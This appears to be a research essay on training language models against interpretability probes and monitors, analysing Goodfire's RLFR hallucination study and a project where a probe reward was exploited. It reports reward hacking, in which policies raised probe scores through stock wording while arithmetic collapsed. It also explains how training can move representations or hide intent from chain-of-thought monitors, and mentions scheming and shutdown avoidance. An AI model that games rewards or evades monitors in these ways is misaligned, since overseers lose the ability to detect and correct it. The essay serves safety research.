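Nanda argues that training generally takes the easiest route to a higher reward. If a policy can earn a high reward only by fooling the detector, the detector has to withstand every method that training might find. But if good behaviour also earns the reward, the detector only has to be harder to fool than the good behaviour is to learn, which is much easier to achieve.

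The formula behind the critics' calculation about missed lies can show how high the bar is. Let p_good be the starting probability of good behaviour and p_evade that of misbehaviour the detector misses. When the reward and the KL penalty balance, evasion is more common than good behaviour only if it earns an extra reward of more than

β × ln(p_good / p_evade)

With RLFR's β of 0.02 and 9,000 honest answers for every missed lie, the threshold is about 0.18, so only the larger bonus in that calculation made missed lies the majority. A β of 0.1 would raise the threshold to about 0.91. A more accurate detector would also raise it by making p_evade smaller.

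The threshold is lower when good behaviour is rare. If honest successes are only ten times as common as undetected cheating, a bonus of about 0.05 is enough at RLFR's β. Nanda's argument therefore applies better to hallucination than to hard programming problems. A model that can't give the correct date can still withdraw the claim, but when it can't solve a coding problem, cheating may be the only way to pass the tests.

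The same argument makes OpenAI's chain-of-thought experiment look less discouraging. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a comment by Josh Levy, who points out that the monitor had access to the models' reasoning but not their tool calls or code edits. A model could satisfy it by cheating as before and leaving the intent out of its reasoning. If the monitor had also had access to the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI excluded the actions to study the pressure on reasoning by itself.

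### How the detector enters training

Nanda distinguishes three ways to use internals. Developers can add a probe's score to the training objective and differentiate through it, add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, or edit the activations during training.

Differentiating through the probe gives the network the most direct instructions for evading it. For a linear probe p = σ(w · a + b), the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is

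p(1 − p)w

If developers penalise a high probe score directly in the loss, each update pushes the activations against w, the direction the probe reads. Shifting them slightly against w is usually much easier than changing all the parts of the network that produce the bad behaviour. When the score only affects the advantage, the update has no term that pushes directly against w. Nanda finds this use less worrying, though he thinks it could still break the probe.

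Editing activations during training doesn't give the policy a score to optimize. Nanda helped develop one such method, CAFT (concept ablation fine-tuning), which removes the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations as it trains. He says it "seems to somewhat work". He expects internals to be most useful when the model could learn either a good or a bad general lesson from the same data. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely.

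The risk also depends on which behaviour developers target. Nanda sees little danger in using a probe to make a model write code with fewer needless error-handling statements, or adapt better to a user's language and culture. He guesses that such uses harm auditing less than using probes to try to make a model safe. A reward against cheating is harder to classify, because it improves the product but might damage detectors of deception in general. RLFR has a similar problem, since its probe measures whether a claim is true, which a lie detector would probably also need to measure.

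*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* objects less to training against careless work and cheating than to training against scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The post says that developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it. One critic replied that training chains of thought to fix ordinary product faults was itself the danger, because developers would lose the evidence they needed to recognise real scheming later.

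### Whether to retrain the probe

A policy may drift until a frozen probe no longer describes it well. Developers could address this by retraining the probe during the run, for example every 100 steps. Nanda thinks this would probably make the reward more effective, but he worries about it more than about using a frozen probe. A frozen probe has one fixed boundary, and if the model's activations move across it, developers can probably fit a new probe afterwards. A regularly retrained probe keeps adapting to these shifts, so the model may eventually learn a representation that no probe of that type can read.

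A commenter on Nanda's post objected that this does not follow. The commenter considered three possible results of training against a probe:

- The behaviour improves and the representation stays where it was.
- The representation moves, but a new probe can find it.
- The representation moves and new probes fail.

Nanda accepts the risk of the last result when developers train against a probe once. The commenter thought that training a second time was about as reasonable a risk as the first. If developers have seen the representation move to a place where a new probe can find it, they have reason to expect another move, but no particular reason to expect that move to defeat new probes. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

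Both could be right, because a small risk adds up over many rounds of retraining. If each round had an independent 2% chance of making the feature unreadable, the total risk would be about 6% after three rounds and 64% after 50. A run as long as RLFR's, with 360 updates, would need only three rounds at Nanda's interval. His worry therefore applies mainly to long runs or very frequent retraining, unless the risk per round is high.

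The commenter also proposed recalculating the probe from labelled examples at every step and letting the gradient pass through that calculation. If the activations for honest and dishonest text shifted together, the probe would shift with them, so the shift would not increase the model's reward. The model could still evade the probe by encoding the difference between honest and dishonest text in a way that no linear probe can read.

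An experiment in *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* supports the commenter's view. The researchers started with models that did not refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them using probes for harmful content. They compared a frozen probe with one they kept updating and one they trained from scratch at every step. With the frozen probe, the models' activations moved across the probe's boundary, but most of their responses remained harmful. Both kinds of retraining substantially reduced harmful responses and made the models modestly less useful. After either kind, a new linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

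The result also supports Nanda's guess that developers can train against a frozen probe and then fit a new one, since the harmful feature remained readable in that case too. But the result may not extend to deception. A model needs to recognise harmful content to understand many ordinary texts, so training may have had little room to alter that feature. The models also tended to interpret harmful requests as innocent ones or change the subject instead of plainly refusing.

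### Keeping one measure out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, sees no strong reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but never on chains of thought. However, he insists on keeping a held-out test of what the model is really thinking, as the last independent check. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* quotes his stricter requirement that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either."

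Under this red line, a developer could train on any kind of signal, including outputs, chains of thought and activations, as long as a sufficiently different measure was kept out of training. To be useful, the held-out measure has to catch misbehaviour that the training signal misses, and it has to keep doing so after the developer trains against that signal.

An example by Matt MacDermott, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts, shows why a detector can be worth more as a check than as a reward. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of the others, but training can easily get around it. If developers add the test to the training objective, they learn to expect a pass from every model, and the chance of an aligned one stays near 10%. If they instead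 discard each model that fails and try another method, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The figure stays at 50% no matter how many models they discard, as long as they don't use the test results to design the next method. Once they use the results that way, the test gradually becomes a training signal.

Kokotajlo considers the chain of thought the best candidate for the held-out measure, although he would prefer several. Holding out the chain of thought would leave room for feature rewards, and it would reverse the critics' plan of keeping activations as the last resort. One argument for the reversal is that people can read a chain of thought directly but need tools to read activations, so they lose less if training changes the activations than if it changes the chain of thought. Developers can also make many different probes, using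 other layers or other training data, and fit new ones after training, whereas they can't recover reasoning that has disappeared from the text by reading the text.

### Reading beliefs without reshaping them

Byrnes thinks ordinary language models are the wrong kind of system for this training. His defence of it, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, takes human compassion as its model. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they don't see or hear it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to activity inside a person's learned model of the world, much as a feature reward responds to a probe.

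Byrnes suggests a simplified picture in which beliefs are a list of numbers b, desires are a list of weights v, and the appeal of a plan is v · b. Reward changes v, while failed predictions change b, so wishing that a friend were well doesn't directly produce the belief that the friend is well. The detector reads b and affects the reward, but the reward does not change b.

Even in the brain, the protection is incomplete. Byrnes believes that many autistic adults learned early in life to avoid eye contact and other triggers of overwhelming social reactions. They may understand that someone is angry but no longer have the usual instant, innate reaction to it. He accepts that the whole approach may fail.

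The frozen copy gives RLFR part of this protection, but the policy itself still doesn't separate knowledge from inclinations. A commenter suggested creating that separation with gradient routing, which confines chosen updates to chosen parameters, so that feature rewards would update only the parameters responsible for inclinations. It is unknown whether a language model has such parameters, or could have them without becoming less capable.

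Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used gradient routing to separate cheating from other behaviour, a more modest goal than separating desires from beliefs. When a monitor detected cheating, they confined what the model learned from it to a designated set of parameters, which they removed after training. This could prevent even cheating that the monitor had missed. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, but they show that developers can use a detector in training without penalising what it detects.

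### How deep the feature goes

The danger may also depend on how much a model could disguise a feature without impairing its own thinking. Two extreme cases from a July 2026 argument illustrate this. In the first, a model has learned to avoid being shut down because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal, and developers train against this with a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features. The probe will probably fail, because the pressure towards the behaviour is strong and the signal is superficial. In the second, developers detect a feature on which much of the model's thinking depends, and use it early in training to steer the model away from a shortcut it doesn't need. Disguising the feature would then harm the model's performance more than giving up the shortcut would.

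On this view, developers need a reason to think the feature will withstand training better than the misbehaviour will. The argument's proponent expects that almost no developers have such a reason. Byrnes allows a similar exception for interpretability thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but considers this unlikely to succeed.

### Which conditions can developers check?

| Condition | What it requires | How to check it |
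|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour is easier than evasion | An honest route to the reward that the policy already finds fairly often | Sample the starting model and label the results by another method. Rare evasions need very large samples |
| No gradient passes through the probe | A score that affects only the advantage | Inspect the training code |
| The probe stays frozen | One probe for the whole run | Inspect the code, then fit a new probe to the finished model |
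| One measure stays out of training | A detector unlike any used for reward | Test it before and after training on known good and bad behaviour |
| Reward cannot reshape beliefs | Separate parameters for beliefs and desires | No established test for language models |
| The feature is hard to disguise | A feature that much of the model's thinking depends on | Delete the feature and measure what the model can no longer do. This gives only indirect evidence |

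Conditions that developers can check in the code are the easiest to verify, but companies can still break them by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to put training pressure on something that developers meant to hold out. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let some graders see chains of thought. OpenAI reran the training for one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its measure of how well monitors could read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls OpenAI's evidence moderately strong because it rules out a very large effect.

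Kokotajlo's condition needs that kind of test, because keeping a detector out of training does not guarantee that it stays accurate. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against a text monitor sometimes made a probe worse, and training against a probe sometimes made a text monitor worse. Mowshowitz's rule has the same weakness. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that models trained only to produce safe-looking outputs can also learn to make their reasoning look safe. A developer who never trained on internals would still have to test whether the detectors worked.

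## Does the rewarded behaviour improve?

RLFR made Gemma's long answers more accurate, but most of the improvement disappears when the trained model runs without the probes. Prasad and colleagues tested the method on 999 questions kept out of training, about 250 each on biography, medicine, law and academic citations. The prompts asked for detailed answers, which gave the model many chances to be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with web search. The untrained model made about 63 claims per answer, of which about 17.5 were false.

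The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is for the whole system. While the policy writes an answer, probes flag claims that are probably false. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 candidate interventions. The system selects the most common action among them (maintain, correct or retract) and uses a reward probe to pick the best candidate of that kind. If that candidate is a correction or retraction, the system adds it to the answer, often with an opening such as "actually, let me check that", and the policy continues writing from there.

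### Rebuilding the 58%

The calculation takes the false claims in the finished answer, adds the true claims that the policy wrongly changed or withdrew, and subtracts the false claims that it repaired:

reduction = 1 − [H + W(1 − S) − C(F + R)] / H₀

H₀ is the number of false claims per answer from the untrained model, and H is the same number for the full system. The probes wrongly flag W true claims per answer, and the policy leaves a share S of them unchanged. The probes also catch C false claims, and the policy successfully corrects a share F of these and retracts a share R.

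For one of the three random seeds that Prasad and colleagues used, the result is

1 − (9.44 + 0.97 − 5.23 × 0.590) / 17.46 = 1 − 7.32 / 17.46 ≈ 58%

S was zero in this case. The same calculation gives 59% and 57% for the other two seeds.

The reduction has three parts, which average 10, 35 and 13 percentage points over the three seeds. The 10 points come from the policy's own answers. Without any interventions, the trained policy made 15.65 false claims per answer instead of 17.46. Someone running the trained model alone would get only this improvement. The policy's own answers improved even though the reward scored only the interventions.

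The 35 points come from placing the interventions in the text, which reduced the number of false claims from 15.65 to 9.44. A false claim early in an answer often leads to others that build on it, and an early correction can prevent them. Reading its own corrections may also make the policy more careful. Some of the drop occurred because these answers contained about five fewer claims. At the trained policy's usual error rate of 25%, that would remove about 1.2 false claims, or a fifth of the drop.

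The last 13 points come from repairs, minus the damage to true claims. A retraction counts as much as a correction here, although it gives the reader less information. In one example, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then wrote that it was not aware of such a decision in 2005 and advised the reader to check. Gemini accepted the retraction, but the reader never learns that the Commission blocked the merger in 2019.

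In the worked example, the policy corrected 21% and retracted 38% of the false claims that the probes caught. If only corrections counted, the total reduction would fall from 58% to 47%. The direct benefit of the repairs would almost disappear, because the policy spoiled 0.97 true claims per answer while correcting 1.12 false ones. The probes also missed about 44% of false claims. With the full system running, more than six false claims per answer still remained without a successful repair.

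### What reinforcement learning added

The same formula gives the reduction for other versions of the system. These figures are for the same seed. The middle column covers interventions that the system records separately without changing the answer.

| Model | No interventions | Recorded separately | Placed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0% | 6% | 32% |
| Trained, one attempt | 10% | 29% | 56% |
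| Trained, best of 32 | 10% | 32% | 58% |

The untrained model reduced errors by 32% with the same probes and with its interventions in the text, so more than half of the headline 58% reduction came without reinforcement learning. Training raised the reduction to 56%, and choosing among 32 candidates added the last two points. Training cut the remaining errors from 11.9 to 7.7 per answer, or by about a third.

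Of the 24 points that training added, about ten came from the policy's own answers, eight from a stronger effect of interventions on later text, and six from better repairs. The eight-point gain is surprisingly small. The untrained model repaired only 22% of the false claims that the probes flagged, yet placing its interventions in the text cut hallucinations by 27 points. The trained model repaired 55%, and placing its interventions in the text cut hallucinations by 35 points. The presence of an intervention therefore seems to matter more than its quality. In a post that Goodfire published about RLFR, Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that part of this effect comes from having interventions in the text at all, and give a similar figure of 24.9 points for the untrained model. A useful control would insert a standard sentence of doubt after each flagged claim, without trying to repair it.

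The fair comparison is between the trained model's 56% and the untrained model's 32%, because each model had one attempt. Using the trained model's 58% instead would give training slightly too much credit, because that result came from 32 attempts, and extra attempts also help the untrained model. When the system recorded interventions separately, choosing among 32 candidates raised the untrained model's reduction from 6% to about 12%.

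Training also helped more than many extra attempts did. When the reward probes chose among 256 candidates per flagged claim, the untrained model corrected 14% of the false claims that the probes caught and retracted 20%. With a single attempt, the trained model corrected 17% and retracted 36%, averaged over the three seeds. This fits a view from *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview about Goodfire's research platform. In it, Dan Balsam says he thinks that training after pre-training mostly makes unlikely behaviours more likely and adds few new abilities. The untrained Gemma could already correct some of its errors, but only 4% of the time on a single attempt.

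### Retractions first, corrections later

Progress during training was uneven. The table shows averages over the three seeds, with one attempt per flagged claim and the answers left unchanged. The percentages are shares of the false claims that the probes detected.

| Training step | Corrected | Retracted | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 17.5 |
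| 96 | 10% | 21% | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 16.4 |
| 300 | 13% | 43% | 15.5 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 15.8 |

By step 60, the policy had learned to retract claims, which was the quickest way to earn reward because withdrawing a claim is easier than replacing it with a true one. But retractions earn less reward when they exceed 40% of the repairs, and by step 96 successful retractions had fallen by more than half while corrections had almost quadrupled. Both then became more common.

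If retractions and corrections count equally, the policy was as good at repairs at step 60 as at the end, with combined success rates of about 53% and 52%. The next 300 steps changed the kind of repair it made and improved its original answers. Those answers had not improved by step 60, so learning to retract false claims did not by itself teach the policy to make fewer of them. They improved as the policy learned to correct claims, perhaps because answering accurately and correcting errors both require it to make better use of what it knows. It may also just have needed more training.

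Prasad and colleagues note that most of the gains came by step 300 but that the correction rate was still rising at step 360. A longer run might therefore produce more corrections, but not necessarily more repairs overall, because retractions fell by more than corrections rose over the last 60 steps.

### True claims that the policy no longer defends

Training also made the model worse at leaving alone true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, which the headline result does not reflect. Before training, the model left alone 29–44% of these claims. After training, it left alone about 0.1% in two of the three seeds and none in the third.

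The reward explains this, because it gave nothing for maintaining a claim. A correction or retraction could earn a positive score, so the policy scored highest by giving up every claim that the probes flagged. The reward probes were also poorly suited to discouraging this, since they were trained only on attempts to repair claims that Gemini had judged false. None of those examples was labelled as a correction that made a true claim false.

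The full system spoils about one true claim per answer and repairs about three false ones, a better ratio than before training, when it spoiled 0.83 and repaired 1.70. Even before training, the model wasn't very selective about which claims it maintained. When Prasad and colleagues collected their training data, it maintained 39% of the claims that Gemini had judged false, which is within the range for true claims. The policy may therefore have lost a general tendency to maintain its claims more than an ability to tell when the probes were wrong.

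The loss would matter more with a less accurate detector. Suppose a fraction q of flagged claims are really false. The trained policy repairs 59% of those and spoils all the others, so its interventions directly remove more errors than they add only if

0.59q > 1 − q

This requires q to be above about 63%. For RLFR, q is about 85%, which is above that threshold. The untrained model would need a q of about 77%, because it repairs so few false claims. But these thresholds give all errors equal weight. A user who asks about a drug dose might be harmed more if the model withdraws a true figure than if it gets a detail wrong elsewhere.

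Developers could probably reduce this drawback with labels they already have. Gemini judged more than three million claims in the training data to be true. A developer could ask the model to intervene on some of these claims and reward it for maintaining them.

A related problem is that the policy can retract too much. In one example, it invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case about taxing stock dividends. When the probes flagged this, the policy withdrew the claim but also wrote that the case did not seem to exist. Gemini counted this as a failed retraction.

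A mistake like this near the start of an answer can ruin the rest. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real case, the policy made a good correction but then wrote that it was not familiar with the case. It kept discussing the case anyway, repeatedly retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of failure in about 3% of answers. They think a more capable model, trained with interventions already in its text, would avoid it.

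### Side effects on ordinary answers

The trained policy did not reduce its errors by saying less. Without interventions, its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the untrained model. With interventions in the text, the average fell to 59.1.

As intended, training also seems to have changed the policy's word choices more on false claims than on true ones, though it affected both. Prasad and colleagues compared the probabilities that the untrained model and the trained policy gave to each possible next token. In answers written by the untrained model, the average divergence was 0.0166 on false claims and 0.0127 on true ones. The gap was similar in answers written by the trained policy, though the differences varied widely between answers.

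To check for less obvious damage, Prasad and colleagues asked Gemini to compare pairs of answers on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, without telling it which model wrote each one. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, or 50.9%. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the test rules out a large loss of quality. It also suggests that 10% fewer hallucinations made little difference to Gemini's overall opinion.

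However, the preference test used answers without interventions. Most of the 58% reduction depends on these interventions, which interrupt each answer about six times to question its content. Some readers may find such answers tiresome or hard to follow, while others may welcome the warnings. The test doesn't show which reaction is more common.

Nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by one point or less. The score on the tenth, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this drop is probably more than chance, although Prasad and colleagues describe the two models as similar on all the benchmarks. The policy may have lost some factual knowledge, or it may only have started phrasing its answers in ways the scoring program did not recognise.

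The scoring program is a weakness in other benchmarks too. The untrained Gemma scored 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, while its developers had reported 83.8. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 72.3 instead of the reported 94.4. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the prompts and the program's method of extracting answers may explain the differences. They tested both of their models under the same conditions, so the comparison is fair, but a test that captures so little of a model's mathematical ability could easily miss damage to it.

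### A text judge and imitation as alternatives

To test whether the probes were useful, Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma grade its own interventions from 1 to 10. They gave the probes and this judge the same 256 candidates for each flagged claim. They report that the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. However, their full results show a gap of 12 to 13 points, with success rates of about 34% for the probes' choices and 22% for the judge's.

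About two-thirds of this gap came from corrections and the rest from retractions. As the number of candidates increased from two to 256, the judge's success rate for corrections rose from about 5% to 6%, while the probes' rate rose from about 6% to 14%. Gemma's activations therefore helped identify good corrections that Gemma could not pick out when asked. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' earlier finding that probes can choose correct answers a model does not usually give.

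The comparison involves selecting outputs, which is easier to test than training. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained a policy with Gemma as the judge, and the policy hallucinated more after training. They think this happened because the judge couldn't tell good interventions from bad ones. They did not repeat the expensive run with their final method, so the earlier result is only weak evidence of how a judge would perform with that method. A stronger judge might also do better, but it would cost more.

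Another alternative is to skip reinforcement learning and train the model to imitate good interventions. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the data they had collected for the reward probes, making two passes in 2,756 updates of 128 examples each. That is about 176,400 examples per pass, close to the number of successful corrections and retractions in the data (about 176,500), so the model was apparently learning from its own successes.

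When interventions were in the text, the imitating model reduced hallucinations by 39.4%, the untrained model by about 32%, and RLFR by more than 55%. When the system recorded interventions separately, the imitating model reduced them by 9.6% and RLFR by 31%. The imitating model retracted about three times as many claims as it corrected, and its original answers did not improve.

Reinforcement learning clearly did better, but it also had much more training data. The policy received scores for 11.8 million interventions, while the imitating model saw about 350,000 examples, counting both passes. The probes made the larger number practical, which is Goodfire's main argument for them. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage would remain with equal computing time. Prasad and colleagues also evaluated the imitating model with only one seed.

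### What the reward cost

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score the first 300 updates would have cost $344,064. This is the price of one web search for each intervention:

32,768 interventions × 300 updates × $0.035 = $344,064

Goodfire's own scoring took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors. At $2.40 per processor per hour, it cost $3,818, which is the basis of the company's 90-fold saving.

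The cost estimate for Gemini is low in that it omits the charge for processing text and the extra interventions that training discards. But the grades used to train and validate the reward probes would add about $23,000 to the cost of the probes, assuming the same price per search and one search per grade. That would reduce their cost advantage from 90 times to about 13.

The labels for the probes that find false claims would cost about $35,000 more, because labelling takes about a million requests to Gemini. It checked the claims in batches of ten, twice each. A developer who used Gemini for the reward but still used probes to flag claims would also have to pay this.

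In the company's post, Prasad and colleagues put the cost of the whole training run at roughly $2,500, which is less than the $3,818 for scoring alone. The two figures must be based on different prices or different ways of counting. Both are far below the estimate for Gemini, and the labels would make up most of the cost of a first run.

### The same grader throughout

Gemini judged the final results with the same prompts and search tools it had used to label the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most labels "internally consistent by construction". Any kind of statement that Gemini judges too generously could therefore raise both the policy's reward and its measured accuracy.

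One of their randomly chosen examples shows how this might happen. The policy cited a study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)" on metabolism and cell death in cancer. After the probes flagged the citation, the policy said that no such study existed and that "numerous studies" supported the general point. Gemini marked this as a successful correction because the new statement was true. A stricter grader might have called it a retraction, since the reader still has no source. Such relabelling would not change the 58%, because corrections and retractions count equally towards it, but it would make the policy look less able to supply missing facts.

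Gemini gave 11.6% of the claims in the training data a third label, for insufficient information, which also covers cases where its two checks disagreed. The evaluation does not count these claims as hallucinations, so a policy could appear to improve by replacing clearly false claims with claims that nobody can check. The check on answer length would not reveal this, because the total number of claims would stay the same.

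Random mistakes by the grader would have the opposite effect and hide some of the improvement. Gemini labelled 27.7% of the untrained model's claims as false, and 24.8% of the trained policy's. If Gemini made errors at the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for their similar system, the true rates would be about 18% and 14%, and the policy's own improvement would be about 24% instead of 10%. Gemini's double checking probably makes its random errors less frequent than this, so the understatement should be smaller.

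The main result is that the full system lowers the share of false claims from about 28% to 13%, after the formula accounts for repairs and damage. People could usually detect a difference that large by checking about 110 claims from each version, or somewhat more because errors within an answer are related. Confirming the 10% improvement in the policy's own answers would take at least 3,600 claims from each model.

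## Does the policy learn the behaviour or exploit the detector?

RLFR's policy became better at repairing false claims as it trained on probe scores. In other experiments with probe rewards, policies raised their scores by exploiting the probe's mistakes, and the share of problems one policy solved fell from 29% to 7%. Neither RLFR nor these other experiments sent a gradient through the probe, so avoiding that gradient, which is Goodfire's main defence, cannot explain the difference by itself.

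### Where the gradient goes

The average reward of a policy on a prompt x is

J = Σ π(y | x) × r(y)

where the sum covers every possible output y. Training moves the weights along the gradient of J, the direction that raises J fastest. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so replacing ∇π with π × ∇ log π gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

This is the average of r × ∇ log π over the policy's own outputs, so training can estimate it from samples. Subtracting a baseline from r gives the advantage.

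The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward therefore only determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the policy sampled. The update uses the probe's score but not its gradient, which would show how to change the activations to raise the score.

This derivation assumes that the score of a given text stays the same when the weights change. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, that assumption fails and the exact gradient has a second part:

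∇J = average of [r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)] + average of [∇r(y)]

The second part measures how changing the weights would change the score of a fixed text. Reinforcement learning leaves this part out by treating each score as a constant. A developer who puts the probe in a differentiable loss on fixed texts trains only on this part.

Suppose a toy network has one set of weights that determines the text, and a separate weight v that sets the activation the probe reads without affecting the text. The probe's score is σ(v), its estimate of the probability that a claim is false. At the start, v is 2 and the score is 0.88. If developers penalise the score in the loss, its gradient with respect to v starts at 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1, and each update lowers v until the probe stops flagging the claim, although the model still makes it. If they use the score only as a reward, v stays at 2, because the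 gradient of log π with respect to v is zero.

### What a frozen copy adds

Real networks have no such separate weight, so an update that changes the text can also shift the activations. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the same false claim may get a better score at update 200 than at update 1. Training can then reinforce outputs whose activations happen to fall on the rewarded side of the probe's boundary, and the internal computations that produced them.

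With a frozen copy, each text's score stays the same throughout training, so the second part of the gradient is zero. Prasad and colleagues also added checks to keep the text natural, and concluded that in this case learning the behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probe.

Rewards that change along with the policy were already a problem before anyone applied probes to language models in this way. In 2023, *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* examined systems that train a policy and its reward model together. The undertrained reward model gave unreliable scores that hindered the policy's learning, and the resulting weak policy hindered the reward model's learning.

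A frozen copy doesn't correct errors that the probe makes from the start. If precise dates were right more often than vague ones in the probe's training data, the probe may score "on 3 May 1974" above "in 1974" even when both are false. The policy then learns to add a day and a month to dates it has made up.

### A probe that selected well and rewarded badly

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, used one probe both to select answers and to reward them. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program gave 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it found no readable answer. With these scores, the researchers could check throughout training whether a higher probe score still meant better arithmetic.

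Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that others had already trained to imitate worked solutions. The model reasons in text and then gives an answer. Over 100 updates with the program's score as the reward, the accuracy of its first answer rose from 29% to 55%. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the token that ends the reasoning, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe's AUC was about 0.98 on 406 held-out problems.

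The probe worked well as a selector. The model solved 54.9% of the problems with a single attempt, and 67.0% when the probe chose one of 16 attempts. The probe's scores also helped identify which answers to trust, since accuracy was 98% on the half of the answers it scored highest.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained for another 100 updates with the probe's score as the only reward. Run A started from the model that reinforcement learning had already improved, and run B started from the model before that training.

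| Update | Run A: probe | Run A: program | Run B: probe | Run B: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Both policies ended with almost perfect probe scores and much worse arithmetic. In a later test, first-answer accuracy fell 31 points for run A, from 55% to 24%, and 22 points for run B, from 29% to 7%. The project's headline loss for run B is this 22-point fall, but its headline loss for run A is 25 points, which is the fall in the program's score during training. That score includes the partial credit for wrong answers.

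A probe used as a selector ranks answers that the model already writes, which resemble the probe's training data. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the model writes, and each update favours whatever the probe scored highest in the last batch. In Run A, the program's score barely improved even at the beginning, rising by 0.01 over the first 20 updates while the probe score rose by 0.11.

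### Style instead of arithmetic

In the solutions used to train the probe, correct answers tended to come with tidy reasoning. To measure this, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock wording, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. Outputs from the model trained on the program's score contained two of the seven on average, and those with more were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32).

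After run B, the average was 4.3. Every output contained at least three kinds, compared with 15% before, and the correlation with correctness fell to 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the policy answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

This is good evidence that run B changed the policy's style and not its arithmetic, but it does not prove that the change in style raised the score. One could test that directly by adding the stock phrases to wrong solutions and running the probe again.

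Run A's policy instead wrote many answers in one output, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as another exploit. But according to their appendix, the training code cut off each output after its first answer, so training probably never rewarded the extra answers.

The policies' scores may also have risen because their activations shifted. Yeung and Ramaswamy say the probe read a frozen model, but they reloaded that model from the latest policy in every round. It therefore lacked the main property of RLFR's frozen copy, which always gives the same text the same score. Scoring the final policies' outputs with the original model would show how much of the increase came from changes in the text.

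### Steering before and after

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction affected the model's answers. They added the direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning, let the model write its answer, and then did the same with a random direction of equal size. Before the probe was used as a reward, its direction did no better than a random one. The differences in accuracy were −7, +2 and −3 points at three increasing strengths.

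After run A, the differences were +4, +8 and −5 points. They were −2, −2 and 0 for a control direction that also predicted correctness but that the training had not rewarded. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimising the probe's score had made the probe's direction partly causal.

The evidence for this is weak. The test used 97 partly written solutions, so the standard error of a difference is about six points, and chance could easily produce the 8-point difference. Most of that difference came from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 24% to 17%, while the probe's own direction raised it only from 24% to 25%. The collapse in accuracy is far too large to be sampling error, though it was seen in only one run from each starting point.

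### Keeping the program in the reward

Two other designs let the probe influence training without a collapse. Both started from the same model as run B and trained for 100 updates.

In one experiment, the reward was the program's score multiplied by the probe's. A wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score, so style alone earned little reward. This protection has a small gap, because a correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 earns less than a wrong one with a probe score of 0.99. On 500 test problems, the policy's first answers were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a policy trained on the program's score alone. The gain is not statistically significant when the analysis counts each problem once.

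In the other design, the policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, the probe chose four for training, and the program scored those four as usual. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly better. The average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which means that at least 9% of outputs contained no answer, though Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret the drop as the policy committing early to a correct answer.

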